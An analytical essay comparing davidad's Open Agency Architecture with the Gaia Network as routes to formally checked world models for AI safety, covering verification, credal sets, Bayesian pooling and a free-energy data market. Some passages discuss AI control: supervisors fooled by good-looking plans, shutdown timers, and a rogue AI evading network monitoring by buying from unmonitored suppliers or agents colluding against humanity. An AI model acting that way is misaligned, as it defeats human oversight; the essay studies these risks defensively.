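# Rafael Kaufmann's Gaia Network and davidad's Open Agency Architecture: two routes to a world model for AI safety

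## What davidad's Open Agency Architecture requires

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA), published by David Dalrymple ("davidad") in December 2022, is a plan for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems without having to trust them. People and AI systems would together write one formal description of how the world works, and an AI system's plan would go ahead only after a proof that, according to that description, the plan is acceptably safe. In *Gaia Network* (2023), Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov endorsed this goal but argued that a massive top-down effort would not achieve it, and that the description has to grow out of many small models that people have their own reasons to build.

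Dalrymple later spent almost three years leading Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that grew out of his plan (ARIA, 2026). Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built software to help farmers and conservation projects measure their effect on the land. Leventov, a writer on AI safety, worked out with Kaufmann how a network of such models could serve Dalrymple's goals.

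### Checking the plan instead of trusting the planner

A world model describes how part of the world behaves and can predict the results of actions. The rules of chess are a very small world model because they determine the next position from the current position and a move. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its game and then uses it to plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad cites MuZero as a precedent for separating jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do: learning how the world works and what people want, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time.

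The case for the separation starts from the limits of testing. An AI system can pass every test and still go wrong in a situation nobody tried, and a system cleverer than its supervisors can produce plans that merely look good to them. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad argues that only a statement about all situations can rule out failure in the untested ones. Formal verification aims to establish such statements by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, relative to a model of its surroundings. Because davidad expects the plans themselves to be incomprehensible, he asks people to check the concepts in the model and the specification, and then has software check the plan. He reasons that scientific principles and requirements are far simpler than engineering blueprints.

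The weak point is that OAA's proofs are relative to a model, and what is proved about a model may not hold in the real world. davidad says he once made this complaint himself against Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI, but he now thinks good enough models are plausible. OAA also only has to carry humanity through what he calls the acute risk period, when people could use AI to destroy or seize the world, or AI systems could do so on their own. It does not have to settle what AI should value forever.

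The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which describes an alternative to a single opaque agent that plans and acts by itself. The alternative works like an organisation in which some AI models propose plans, independent ones criticise and compare them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen steps within budgets and deadlines.

### Writing down the world and the wishes

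AI services that davidad calls modellers first draft pieces of the world model from scientific data and human ideas, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), a walkthrough that davidad proofread, describes the modellers as language models close to general human ability and the reviewers as checking the result line by line. The world model would span many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, and use only the scale needed for a given question. It can generally ignore the molecules in a room, but if a robot is doing a chemistry experiment there, it needs the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion.

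Some modellers have the more adversarial job of looking for sequences of events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising. Such a sequence suggests that something in the model is wrong or missing. A version-control system like those programmers use tracks each edit, who has approved it, and where reviewers have agreed to disagree.

Elicitors are AI services that help people state what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some search for scenarios that satisfy every stated wish but that people would still hate. Most of the wishes are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, and davidad would express many of them as rules against crossing boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. He says these rules could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows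 inside the boundary. Stakeholders could add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

Even a limited task is dangerous if a system tries to make success as likely as possible, because gaining more power would nearly always raise the probability of success slightly. So davidad would give a plan no extra credit for exceeding a reasonable probability of success, say 98%, and would penalise it for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI.

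### Worst cases and averages

Nobody knows which model of the world is right, and OAA does not require anyone to pick. It uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions held open together, so that one can judge a plan by its worst result across all of them. (The OAA literature often says "infra-Bayesian"; in the 2022 post davidad mostly means credal sets by it.)

Take an invented case. Three models give a plan a 0.1%, a 0.2% and a 3% chance of disaster, and the limit is 1%. An analyst who trusts the models with weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 computes the average:

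0.60 × 0.1% + 0.39 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 3% = 0.168%

The plan easily passes when judged by the average but fails when judged by its worst case, 3%. A credal set also contains every weighted blend of its members, but any blend of the three figures lies between 0.1% and 3%, so the worst case stays the same. The two verdicts differ because the average gives the pessimistic model a weight of 0.01. If the analyst had good grounds for that weight, the average is the better guide and the worst-case rule rejects a good plan. For a catastrophe with no track record, however, it seems more likely that the weight was a guess, in which case the average looks more precise than it is.

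Adding a model to the set can make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged, but it can't improve it, so a set broad enough to contain the truth may be so broad that no useful plan passes. One commenter on davidad's post, restating part of the plan, thought much of the work was in making the set broad enough to expose the harm hidden in a hostile plan while still letting some workable plan pass. According to the commenter, davidad agreed that a toy demonstration should be possible. The method also doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of, as Kolly and Segerie concede.

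A penalty for departing from the status quo gives the system a reason to control people, so that they behave as forecast. To counter this, davidad also uses credal sets to keep the model deliberately vague about human decisions. If people might do almost anything, he argues, the most effective way to limit the worst-case departure is not to interfere with them. This argument needs a definition of "departure", which the list doesn't contain. A commenter asked how one could define it so as to forbid propaganda while permitting the countless side effects of any large project.

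### From search to deployment

Given a model and a set of wishes, a learning system searches by trial and error inside the model for policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Meanwhile, a verified simulator finds ways the current policy could fail and feeds them back into the training. It uses branch and bound, an algorithm that splits the range of possibilities into parts, computes a guaranteed limit for each part, and splits further wherever the limit is too loose to be conclusive. AI systems can suggest where to split. Bad suggestions make the calculation slower but cannot make its answer wrong, so davidad is willing to use very powerful, untrusted AI for this step. He wants the output to be a proof certificate, an argument that a small, separately verified program can check.

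Several policies may survive. A bargaining solver computes how each stakeholder would fare under each of them and selects one where no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. In the 2023 list, davidad calls for a Nash bargain, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement. He sets that fallback as a lottery in which one randomly drawn party dictates the outcome. A commenter pointed out that this fallback gives parties more influence the crueler their aims are. If a few fanatics want an AI to torment all heretics, everyone else would accept very bad terms to avoid the chance that a fanatic wins the lottery. A safety specification could exclude the worst of these threats, but the parties, presumably including the fanatics, would first have to agree on it.

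Stakeholders next receive reports on the proposed policy and on what is likely to happen without it, and they decide, perhaps by weighted majority, whether to deploy it. The deployed top-level policy makes only broad decisions and delegates detailed jobs to short-lived task policies, each with a narrow scope and a deadline. It gets its information about the world from a large ensemble of separate estimators, which makes tampering harder.

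### Four hypotheses

The plan works, davidad writes, if four hypotheses are true.

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people and AI can build a purely descriptive world model that captures the important dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period. Some group of humans must also fully understand the model. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad expects this to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer of their walkthrough found that very implausible, and doubted that the approach could prove even a robot factory safe, a task the reviewer considered about the minimum for a useful AI system.

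The deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns the specification. It holds that there are features of a course of events that humans can understand, that human survival is highly probable if all of these features are kept near zero, and that available technology can keep them there. davidad compares this to protecting hearing, since a person can know that ears are safe below 80 decibels without understanding music.

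A sceptic commenting on the 2022 post doubted that anyone could tell a good specification from a bad one, because specifications of what people want tend to be large and people judge formal statements poorly even at a few hundred lines. Approving the specification would take informal judgement anyway, so the sceptic asked why we shouldn't rely on that judgement directly. davidad replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent, and that he needs only a conservative property that limits the worst outcomes and secures some minimum of good ones, much as laws do. As for size, he hopes the right abstractions will be very compact. He also points to code review at Google, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines, and he would let AI assistants help readers but never replace their understanding. The Google comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers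 also learn about their mistakes by running the code, and people would have few chances to learn that way about a specification of "no catastrophe".

The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that AI-assisted proof search can establish tight enough bounds on a policy's behaviour soon enough to be useful. Kolly and Segerie cite progress from verifying networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to about a million in 2022, but they found model checking of systems that learn to act only in simple environments. When a commenter called the state space hopelessly large, davidad answered that software can group states together and still obtain valid bounds in finite time. The bounds may be too loose to justify using the policy, in which case it stays in the box. He does not expect existing methods to scale well without powerful AI guiding the search.

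The last requirement is the time-bounded optimisation thesis, which holds that training can produce capable systems that stop at a deadline and avoid locking in the future. The proposed method is a shutdown timer that makes reward negative if a system runs past its limit. Although davidad is "pretty confident" in this thesis, the length of the limit is less settled. The 2022 post allows the top-level policy decades, whereas Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for it and a minute for a task policy. The choice matters for deontic sufficiency because a partial list of harms that is adequate for a few weeks may not be adequate for thirty years.

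If any of the four fails, davidad claims, the failure will be detectable before deployment, and the attempt will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because nothing is deployed without a proof, but much less so for the scientific and deontic hypotheses. A proof can be valid even if the world model omits a mechanism of harm or the specification omits a harm. The proof takes both as premises, so it cannot expose a gap in either. The modellers and elicitors that look for surprises might find such a gap, as might human reviewers, but these checks are fallible. Even a harmless flop could come at a bad time. Kolly and Segerie think the plan needs AI very close to human level, and major labs willing to stop building larger models for at least a year.

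The Open Agency Architecture does not have to begin at full scale. When a commenter called the proposal far too ambitious and suggested steering simpler worlds first, davidad agreed to start with worlds "far simpler" than ours, using highly stylised models in which forecasters predict the results of actions and stakeholders say how much they value each result. So "top-down" describes the design's end point more than its first step. The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's walkthrough also starts small, with a toy version of *Super Mario* and a model of electricity grids. Only later does it call for commitments from the major labs, by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium by 2029.

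## How the Gaia Network would share and pay for knowledge

The Gaia Network would link small models belonging to farmers, scientists and companies through a common protocol, so that each model could use what the others had learned. When Kaufmann and Leventov proposed it, Kaufmann's company had built a prototype for farmland, but nobody had built the network itself, so most of what follows describes a design.

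### A web of models

In *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov define a Gaia agent, or node, as a model with a machine-readable context. The context specifies what the model is about (for example, one square of farmland), which sensors or data streams feed it, which equipment it controls, if any, and how these connect to the model's variables. A battery controller that decides when to store power, given spot prices and the weather forecast, could be a Gaia agent. So could a soil sensor with a trivial model that only passes on its readings. A context can also cover a whole class, such as all farms, in which case the agent holds what the individual farms have in common. A single Gaia agent may both model and act, unlike in OAA, which keeps the two separate.

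Kaufmann compares the network to the Web, with models in place of pages and the Gaia protocol in place of HTTP, the rules browsers and servers use to exchange pages. Through the protocol, agents would publish models, find other agents' models, update shared ones, and ask what would probably happen if someone carried out a plan. Unlike HTTP, which carries any content, the Gaia protocol would require every model to have a context and to permit at least approximate Bayesian inference, which means starting from a probability distribution and revising it as data come in. A model that meets both conditions amounts to a claim about a specific thing, including how uncertain the claim is.

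The Gaia Network could hold several rival models of the same farm, unlike Wikipedia, where editors have to agree on the text of a single article on each subject. Users would pick whichever model predicts best for them, as they pick between competing websites.

### A maize study on the network

Kaufmann and Leventov illustrate the protocol with a plant geneticist who wants to know how much a new maize strain raises yields. Their invented data cover eight harvests from four fields over two seasons. The ordinary strain averaged 16.25 and the new one 35.75 (they give no units), but the fields also differ in soil and rainfall, so the model also has a parameter for each of those effects.

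Every parameter needs a starting belief, called a prior. For the effect under test, researchers usually choose a vague prior to avoid assuming their conclusion. For background quantities, such as the effect of rain, they would do better to base the prior on earlier studies, but a real model may have thousands of parameters, and nobody has time to search the literature for each one.

On the network, the geneticist would attach a label from a shared catalogue, the Gaia Ontology, to a parameter. Software would then fetch the estimates that other studies have published under that label, pool them into one weighted estimate, and use the result as the prior. The geneticist would fit the model to the eight harvests and publish the updated estimate, called the posterior, while keeping the harvest data private. Other studies that use the label would take in the update, and so would higher-level models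 that depend on it, such as a forecast of global food security.

All this relies on people meaning the same thing by a label, and Kaufmann and Leventov's own pseudocode uses one inconsistently. It labels the yield gain as a percentage but adds it to the ordinary strain's yield as an amount. A pooled gain of 15 per cent would therefore enter the model as 15 units, although 15 per cent of 16.25 is only about 2.4. Kaufmann and Leventov expect mismatches between studies and propose "lens" models that translate from one to another and account for whatever the translation loses, but somebody still has to notice that a lens is needed.

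Each node chooses its own weights for the pooling, using any method it likes. A simple method adds up the credit that other nodes have given a study. More elaborate methods check the pattern of mutual endorsements for signs of fraud, or consider the publisher's credentials, the model's code and outside checks of the data. The pooled estimate can therefore differ from node to node. If two studies report gains of 10 and 20, a node that gives the study reporting 10 three times as much weight as the other gets 12.5, and a node that weights them equally gets 15. Kaufmann and Leventov expect nodes to settle on good weighting methods over time, which is part of their argument that the network would converge on the truth.

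Private data make this judgement harder. In an April 2023 draft of the architecture, Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team have each agent store a signed record of the model, context and resulting update for every computation. An auditor could rerun a random sample, or the agent could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing the inputs. Either check would catch a faked calculation, but not false harvest data entered by a geneticist.

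### What a borrowed estimate is worth

Each node would also measure how much an estimate from elsewhere helped it. The measure is variational free energy, a score for how badly a model and its current beliefs account for the data. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, write it as

F = −E_q[ln p(x, o)] + E_q[ln q(x)]

Here o is the observation (the trial's result) and x is the hidden quantity (the true yield gain). The model assigns x and o a joint probability p(x, o), q is the node's current belief about x, and E_q is an average over that belief. The first term is high when the belief favours values of x that fit badly with the data or the prior. The second is high when the belief is narrow, so precision that the data don't justify raises the total.

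The same quantity can be split another way:

F = D_KL(q ‖ p(x|o)) − ln p(o)

The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the node's belief and the exact Bayesian answer. It is never negative, and it vanishes when the node computes the answer exactly. F then reaches its minimum, −ln p(o), which records how improbable the model made the data before seeing them. Better calculation can't lower that figure, but a better prior can. (Kaufmann and Leventov informally describe zero as the ideal. For a continuous quantity F can fall below zero, and its level depends on the units of measurement, so what matters is the difference between two values of F on the same data.)

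Take an invented trial that measures a gain of 22 with a standard deviation of 5, or 22 ± 5 for short, and assume that everything follows a normal distribution. If the prior is m ± s, the minimum of F is

½ ln[2π(s² + 5²)] + (22 − m)² / [2(s² + 5²)]

The first term penalises a prior for being spread out, and the second for missing. A vague prior of 0 ± 20 scores 3.94 + 0.57 = 4.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A pooled prior of 15 ± 5 scores 2.87 + 0.49 = 3.36 nats.

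| Prior | Belief after the trial | F (nats) | Value compared with the vague prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, 0 ± 20 | 20.7 ± 4.9 | 4.51 | – |
| Pooled, 15 ± 5 | 18.5 ± 3.5 | 3.36 | +1.15 |
| Wrong, −15 ± 5 | 3.5 ± 3.5 | 16.56 | −12.05 |

One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, so a value of 1.15 nats means that the pooled prior made the actual result about three times as probable as the vague prior did. The wrong prior made it about 170,000 times less probable. It also led to a belief exactly as narrow as the good one, so the mistake shows up in F but not in the ± figure. But F compares the prior only with this node's model and data. If the trial was faulty and the true gain was −15, the node would give a low score to a sound source.

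The value also depends on what the receiver already knows. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three agents, likened to birds watching for a predator, each able to see about a third of the horizon. Sharing beliefs mostly lowered their free energy. The bird that saw the intruder last gained most, while the first to see it did slightly worse at one step, apparently because the others' reports distracted it. A Gaia node that finds an update harmful could ignore it, keep it in case later data support it, or learn to treat that source as less precise.

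### Evidence that comes back

Suppose the pooled evidence reaches the node twice, once from the network and once from a seed company whose estimate rests on the same studies. If the node treats the two as independent, its prior narrows to 15 ± 3.5 and its estimate after the trial becomes 17.3 ± 2.9. The correct estimate is still 18.5 ± 3.5, because the seed company's report adds no new evidence. Counting the same studies twice makes the node's estimate too precise and moves it away from the node's own trial result.

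Free energy (F) is a poor way to detect the duplicate. F is 3.38 nats with the duplicate and 3.36 without it, but a truly independent second estimate with the same figures would also give 3.38. If the trial result had been within about 6.6 of 15, the duplicate would have lowered F, and the node would have credited the seed company with useful knowledge.

Engineers who combine data from networks of sensors call the problem double counting or rumour propagation. In *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026) analyse robots that start from a common belief, add their own observations and then merge their beliefs by multiplying them. The merged belief includes the starting belief once for every robot. If the beliefs are normal distributions, each merger of n beliefs multiplies the precision (one over the squared standard deviation)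 by at least n, whatever the robots observed. Ten nodes that all started at ± 5 would reach ± 0.5 after two mergers without any new data.

The remedy is for each robot to share only the evidence it has added since the last merger. The geneticist would publish 22 ± 5, the trial's own contribution, instead of 18.5 ± 3.5, which already includes the pool. Another remedy is to multiply the finished beliefs and divide out the n − 1 surplus copies of the common belief. This is riskier when messages arrive late, because dividing by an outdated belief can produce nonsense such as a negative precision. Both remedies assume that the robots' observations are independent given the true value. Two farm models that use the same faulty satellite image would violate that assumption.

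Gaia's pooling step gives some protection against double counting. Kaufmann and Leventov describe the pooled distribution as one whose mean and variance are a weighted average, or some other combination, of the published ones. Under a plain average, two copies of 15 ± 5 give 15 ± 5, so the duplicate doesn't narrow the uncertainty. But the plain average is too cautious when the studies are independent, since two independent studies at 15 ± 5 ought to give 15 ± 3.5. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, make the same criticism of covariance intersection, a standard method that also uses weighted averaging.

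This protection ends when the node combines the pooled estimate with its own data and publishes the result. If the geneticist adds a third season and reruns the whole model, the model counts the first two seasons again, because the pooled estimate already includes them. In Friston's simulation, no bird hears its own call, so a bird's belief can't come directly back to it. But the belief can still return through another bird, and the birds pass on their priors together with their evidence.

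The design has features that could be used to prevent double counting. A researcher can switch off the import for any parameter, which isolates what the study itself found. The network's append-only records might also let a node trace what went into an estimate. That matters because, as *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) points out, whoever combines the estimates often lacks the details of how each contributor used prior information. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) shows that the exact method requires a node to know the pedigree of every piece of information it has sent or received. Kaufmann and Leventov don't require any of this in the protocol, and Kaufmann's 2023 draft left the details of pooling to a paper then forthcoming. The consortium's design asserts that nodes exchanging estimates directly are guaranteed to approach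 the true shared value, if slowly, but that can't hold if they simply multiply finished posteriors.

Guarding against duplicates by default would be safer than making it optional, because duplicates are getting easier to make. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) treats the old problem of dependent sources as newly urgent because systems of AI agents can easily multiply and reword reports. Any user could start a Gaia node, so one person could strengthen an estimate by publishing it through fifty nodes.

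### From private value to a price

When a reader of the original proposal asked for a concrete example of someone the network would help, one of the two authors imagined a start-up that wants to sell anonymised user data from its nutrition app to hedge funds trading food shares. At present the start-up has to bargain with each fund separately and has no principled way to set a price. On the network it would publish a description of the data, and the platform would find buyers and pay the start-up fairly.

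The consortium's working design for such a market begins with a private ledger, in which each node records every piece of information it has received, the source, and the resulting change in free energy. The node adds any improvement in expected free energy, a related score for how well its plans should turn out, so it can credit information for improving a decision as well as a belief.

A node uses these records to work out its willingness to pay, which is the most it would give a particular source for one more item on a particular subject. The seller has a minimum price, which might cover its data and computing costs, or be zero if the owner wants to give the knowledge away. The two agree on a price between these amounts, the seller hands over the data, and the buyer credits the seller with that many nats on a global ledger, in a unit called FERN.

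The buyer and seller agree on the price beforehand, so the buyer has to allow for the chance that the knowledge is bad. In the maize example, a good estimate gains the buyer 1.15 nats and a wrong one loses about 12. A node that could never undo a purchase should therefore pay nothing to a source with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. In practice, a node could accept more risk because it could discard the estimate later. Sellers who repeatedly supply bad knowledge would get lower prices as buyers' records of them get worse.

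Kaufmann's group argues that such a market would reward general knowledge. Suppose Alice has a model that predicts her Wisconsin farm very well but is useless for any other. Nobody will buy it. If she gives it away, another farmer may adapt it and owe her nothing for the gains, because a buyer owes the source only for the value of the original. Alice does better with a two-layer model. The upper layer estimates something that farmers everywhere care about, such as the average growth rate of maize, and the lower layer adapts that estimate to her fields. She can learn little about maize in general from her own data, so she also has a reason to buy from others. She and Bob, a farmer in New Zealand, can each use the other's upper-layer estimate as a prior.

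This is a good reason to build the upper layer, but trading estimates there creates a double-counting problem. If Bob buys Alice's estimate, combines it with his own and sells the result, a third farmer who buys from both of them pays for Alice's evidence twice and counts it twice.

*Gaia Network* concedes that the step from free-energy accounting to automatic pricing needs more work, including on fungibility, or whether one node's nat can stand in for another's. In the maize example, replacing the vague prior with the pooled one is worth 1.15 nats, but replacing the wrong prior with the same pooled one is worth 13.2. A node that starts with a worse prior records more nats for the same knowledge, and it isn't obvious that the seller did eleven times as much good. For prizes in science, Kaufmann and Leventov suggest a correction factor for each field, without saying how to choose it.

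How to assign credit is also unsettled. If two sources supply equally good, overlapping estimates, the first to arrive is credited with 1.15 nats and the second with roughly zero. Kaufmann's 2023 draft mentions Shapley values, which average a contributor's added value over every possible order of arrival and would give each source a little over half a nat. The later private ledgers instead record value at the moment of receipt. The network's designers list as an open question whether passing messages between nodes is enough to assign credit well. One contributor to the design, apparently Leventov, was sure that trading FERN would not achieve this by itself and expected each field to need its own complicated engineering. The prototype's pilot did not include full versions of the free-energy economy or the trust models.

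### Who would pay

Kaufmann and Leventov expect most of the demand to come from decision engines, software that queries the network to compare the likely results of possible actions. In their example, the manager of Ada's Acres, a 30,000-hectare farm in the American Midwest, faces worsening soil and weeds that increasingly resist herbicide. The farm's software would use what other farms have learned to simulate different seeds and practices, and estimate the next harvest, the chance of crop failure and the state of the soil years later.

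A buyer like this values nats only when they change a decision. Suppose the new maize pays for itself on one farm if the gain exceeds 12. A farmer who judges by the average would plant it whether the estimate is 20.7 or 18.5, so the pooled prior's 1.15 nats don't change the decision. On a farm where the break-even gain is 19.5, the same prior reverses it. If decision engines pay for knowledge according to its effect on choices, the second farmer would bid for that estimate and the first would not. Modellers could then use the bids to see where a better model is worth building.

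Kaufmann and Leventov also imagine a larger buyer, the food company Acme Foods, whose suppliers are all on the network and give it limited access to their models. The company wants to protect itself against shortages and has a long list of possible investments in precision farming, genetics and soil restoration. Its decision engine would run combinations of these investments through the suppliers' models under different assumptions about climate and pests, and return those that no alternative beats on every count.

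## Kaufmann's case for growing the model piece by piece

In *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov share davidad's aim of getting through the acute risk period safely without having to give AI all human values. They also agree with him that people should express preferences about states of a shared world model, such as how much nitrate ends up in a river, instead of designing a reward for each AI system. A farmer, a water company and an AI system can then bargain over the same nitrate figure.

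Kaufmann and davidad disagree about who should build the model and in what order. In the wiki entry *Open Agency Architecture*, last updated in 2024, Lakin, Leventov and niplav describe Gaia as a variant of an open agency architecture that is related to davidad's plan but not directly descended from it.

### Safety as a by-product

Kolly and Segerie expected OAA's world model to be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. In an illustrated primer from January 2024, Kaufmann answers that safety would be a "fringe benefit" of the Gaia Network. Farmers, scientists and companies would share what they know because they gain from it now. Decision engines could then use the same models to estimate the risk of an AI system's planned actions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed giving that job to a gatekeeper, a system that blocks other systems' dangerous actions. Kaufmann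 claims that, apart from some cheap infrastructure work, this needs only motives people already have, so it wouldn't depend on AI safety funders or political will.

A commenter on the original proposal, whom Kaufmann addresses as Steven, asked for examples of Gaia agents and of what anyone would gain from them. Leventov listed several, including agents that recommend reading and advise on spending. Steven replied that people could already build all of these without having heard of Gaia. Leventov conceded that a network with few models on it would offer its members little or no advantage. Steven, who said the subject was outside their field, had tried to read all the linked material and still couldn't make up one story about someone whose costs the network would lower.

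Kaufmann answered with the example of his own company's users. After long conversations with people in farming, climate and conservation, he had concluded that too little money goes into restoring land because investors can't check what a project achieves. The existing measurement products are closed. A buyer of carbon credits can't find out why the software used a particular figure for the carbon stored in a hectare, or why it recommended soybeans and alfalfa over maize. Kaufmann's software would show that reasoning while keeping the farm's data private. The first farmers would use models built from published research, and their results would improve the estimates for later farmers. The network could then expand into industry through greenhouses, which also need models of energy use.

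This identifies a user with a real problem, but the first farmer's benefit comes from an open model based on published research, which a single company could supply without any network. The network only helps once other farmers have joined, as Leventov had conceded.

Even a thriving network might do little for safety. Farmers and food companies will pay for models of maize and rainfall, but a gatekeeper needs models of engineered viruses and of AI systems' behaviour. Most of the people those models would protect are not customers of a decision engine, so somebody would have to fund the work deliberately. A risk estimate also protects nobody unless AI developers act on it. When Agustín Covarrubias, a commenter on the primer, asked why AI companies would go along with this, Leventov said he didn't know. He suggested that they might come to think it safe or face economic pressure to join, and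 said that every AI safety plan has to answer the same question. That is fair, but it means the plan again needs the political will that Kaufmann hoped to do without.

### Small loops and rare disasters

A Gaia agent models and acts in a single loop, tied to one farm or one battery. Kaufmann and Leventov say this gives agents "epistemic skin in the game", because the loop tests every model against reality with as little delay as possible. They expect many small loops to be harder to fool than one loop for all of civilisation.

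This argument is convincing for ordinary risks. If a crop fails once in a thousand seasons, ten thousand farms will see about ten failures a season, while a single farm might wait centuries for one. But a loop only tests the actions that somebody takes. If a farm agent wrongly predicts that soybeans will fail, it won't recommend them, and nothing will correct the error unless another farm plants some. Nobody should try an action that might kill everyone, so a loop can't safely test predictions about it.

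The scoring makes this worse. Suppose one model puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe that nobody would survive at 0.1%, and another puts it at 3%. Each quiet year favours the optimistic model by

ln(0.999 / 0.970) ≈ 0.03 nats

After a quiet century, the odds in favour of the optimistic model are about 19 times what they were at the start. A catastrophe would add 3.4 nats to the pessimistic model's relative score at once, but nobody would be left to record them. The optimistic model therefore has the better score for as long as anyone is there to check, whichever model is right. Adding more farms doesn't help, because there is only one world to observe. Small loops can test parts of the explanation, such as how fast a disease spreads between herds, but getting from those parts to a global catastrophe still relies on theory, as it does in OAA.

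### Starting before the mathematics is ready

People could begin building the Gaia Network now, without first formalising every model, preference and constraint. Kaufmann and Leventov compare it with current practice, in which regulators, companies and think tanks analyse risks separately and share little with one another. A network of approximate models would improve on that.

Growing the model piece by piece gives up the guarantees that davidad wanted a formal model for. Kaufmann and Leventov say Gaia would take over OAA's version control for models and preferences, its task policies, its state estimators and part of the modellers' work, but they don't list the verified simulator, which produces those guarantees. Without a worst-case bound, a decision engine would probably judge a plan by a weighted average, which can hide a danger that one credible model predicts. If the weights come from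 track records, they will favour models that assign rare catastrophes a lower probability.

Kaufmann and Leventov propose starting with existing Bayesian tools, developing tools for credal sets in parallel, and switching when those are ready. They think that even if the work on credal sets stalls, an ordinary Bayesian network would probably still be better than none. Kaufmann regarded infra-Bayesianism as a red herring because he thought ordinary Bayesian models could meet the same requirements if they properly accounted for their context.

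Switching from an average to a worst case would be harder than it sounds, because the other models would no longer dilute a bad one. If anyone can publish a model and every model enters the credal set, one contributor who predicts disaster can block any plan. In OAA, people review the models first. An open network would need reviewers too, and they would hold much of the power that Kaufmann wants to spread among many owners.

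*Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, a 2023 plan by Turan, Collins and colleagues that davidad helped to write, proposes a middle course. It would start with small decision tools, for jobs such as dividing a public budget or running an electricity grid, and work up to the full OAA. Kaufmann and Leventov thought this eased OAA's up-front demands "only a little".

### Markets and planners

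Kaufmann and Leventov ask who would train and run OAA's task policies and what legal status these would have. They also ask whether the policies would at some level hand over to ordinary companies, or whether OAA implies "a planned economy all the way down". In the comments, Leventov says that the plan apparently requires abolishing much of the current economic system.

davidad's plan is as vague about politics as they say, but it doesn't look like a planned economy. Kolly and Segerie leave open whether the stakeholders are countries, companies, religions or future generations, and how much weight each would get. But most of the specification consists of prohibitions, davidad penalises departures from the status quo, and the task policies should ideally respect the boundaries of existing entities. A system built like this could leave most buying and selling alone. Where it did intervene,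 the intervention could be drastic. Kolly and Segerie's examples of what stakeholders might choose are "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot, so it matters a great deal who the stakeholders are.

Gaia has a political problem of its own. Kaufmann and Leventov compare decision engines to regulators, which can make a bank change its risk model, break up a company or create a state-owned one. Regulators get these powers from the law, but the proposal doesn't explain how a decision engine would get them. Like OAA, Gaia also leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and how to combine stakeholders' preferences. Leventov told Covarrubias that much remains to be done on both questions and that Gaia would rely on other projects for solutions.

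The argument about politics stems from a disagreement about the size of the project. Kaufmann and Leventov want essentially all scientists and industrial researchers to contribute to the world model, and they doubt that the way physicists collaborate at CERN could grow a thousandfold. davidad expects the project to cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie explain that the model can leave out advanced physics, because an AI system that has to pass the safety check will avoid risky physics experiments. If a model that small is enough, a few thousand paid specialists might build it, and the case for market incentives becomes much weaker. But Kolly and Segerie also fear that the model might need a large portion of all human knowledge, in which case Kaufmann is right to worry about who will supply it.

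### An unfinished network as a safety net

OAA may not be ready before rogue AI systems become dangerous. Kaufmann and Leventov argue that Gaia could help even if it never produced a transformative AI system. If a "significant portion" of economic activity ran through the network, they say, a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources unnoticed, because the network would be transparent, resist manipulated models and have mechanisms against collusion.

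They don't say how large a portion would be enough. Suppose a rogue AI needs to make ten purchases, and half of all suppliers are on the network. If it picks suppliers at random, the chance that all ten purchases escape the network is 1 in 1,024. If it can tell who has joined, it can make all ten purchases from the other half, and the network detects none of them. The same is true at 90% coverage if every product has one supplier outside the network. Covering every source of a few goods that a rogue AI can't do without, perhaps advanced chips, therefore matters more than covering a large share of the economy. Kaufmann would begin with farms and food companies, which are a poor place to start for this purpose.

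Transparency also conflicts with privacy. Companies would join partly because they could keep their data private, and a rogue AI with a node could do the same.

The mechanisms against collusion don't exist yet. Kaufmann and Leventov admit that Gaia agents might in theory collude against humanity. They say their design fits six principles that Drexler proposed for preventing this, but that the principles still need to be formalised and proved. They consider open competition Gaia's core feature relative to OAA, but admit that it creates "stronger pressure" to upgrade Gaia agents into general AI systems, which could defeat the safeguards. They count this as a possible extra risk of Gaia over OAA. The admission is serious because both projects aim to end the acute risk period partly by limiting the spread of such systems.

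### Would the network converge on the truth?

None of this helps if the network's models are wrong. Kaufmann and Leventov offer what they call a heuristic argument that the models would converge on the truth and withstand attack.

The argument has two parts. First, the network will approach the truth to the extent that nodes can filter out bad contributions. As nodes add data to the shared estimates, later observations gradually correct earlier errors. Second, filtering takes little effort to the extent that the network already holds true knowledge. Nobody can delete old entries, so bad models add noise without replacing what was there, and nodes can change the weights later. Kaufmann and Leventov compare this to an immune system and claim that the network becomes more robust as the number of erroneous models it takes in grows.

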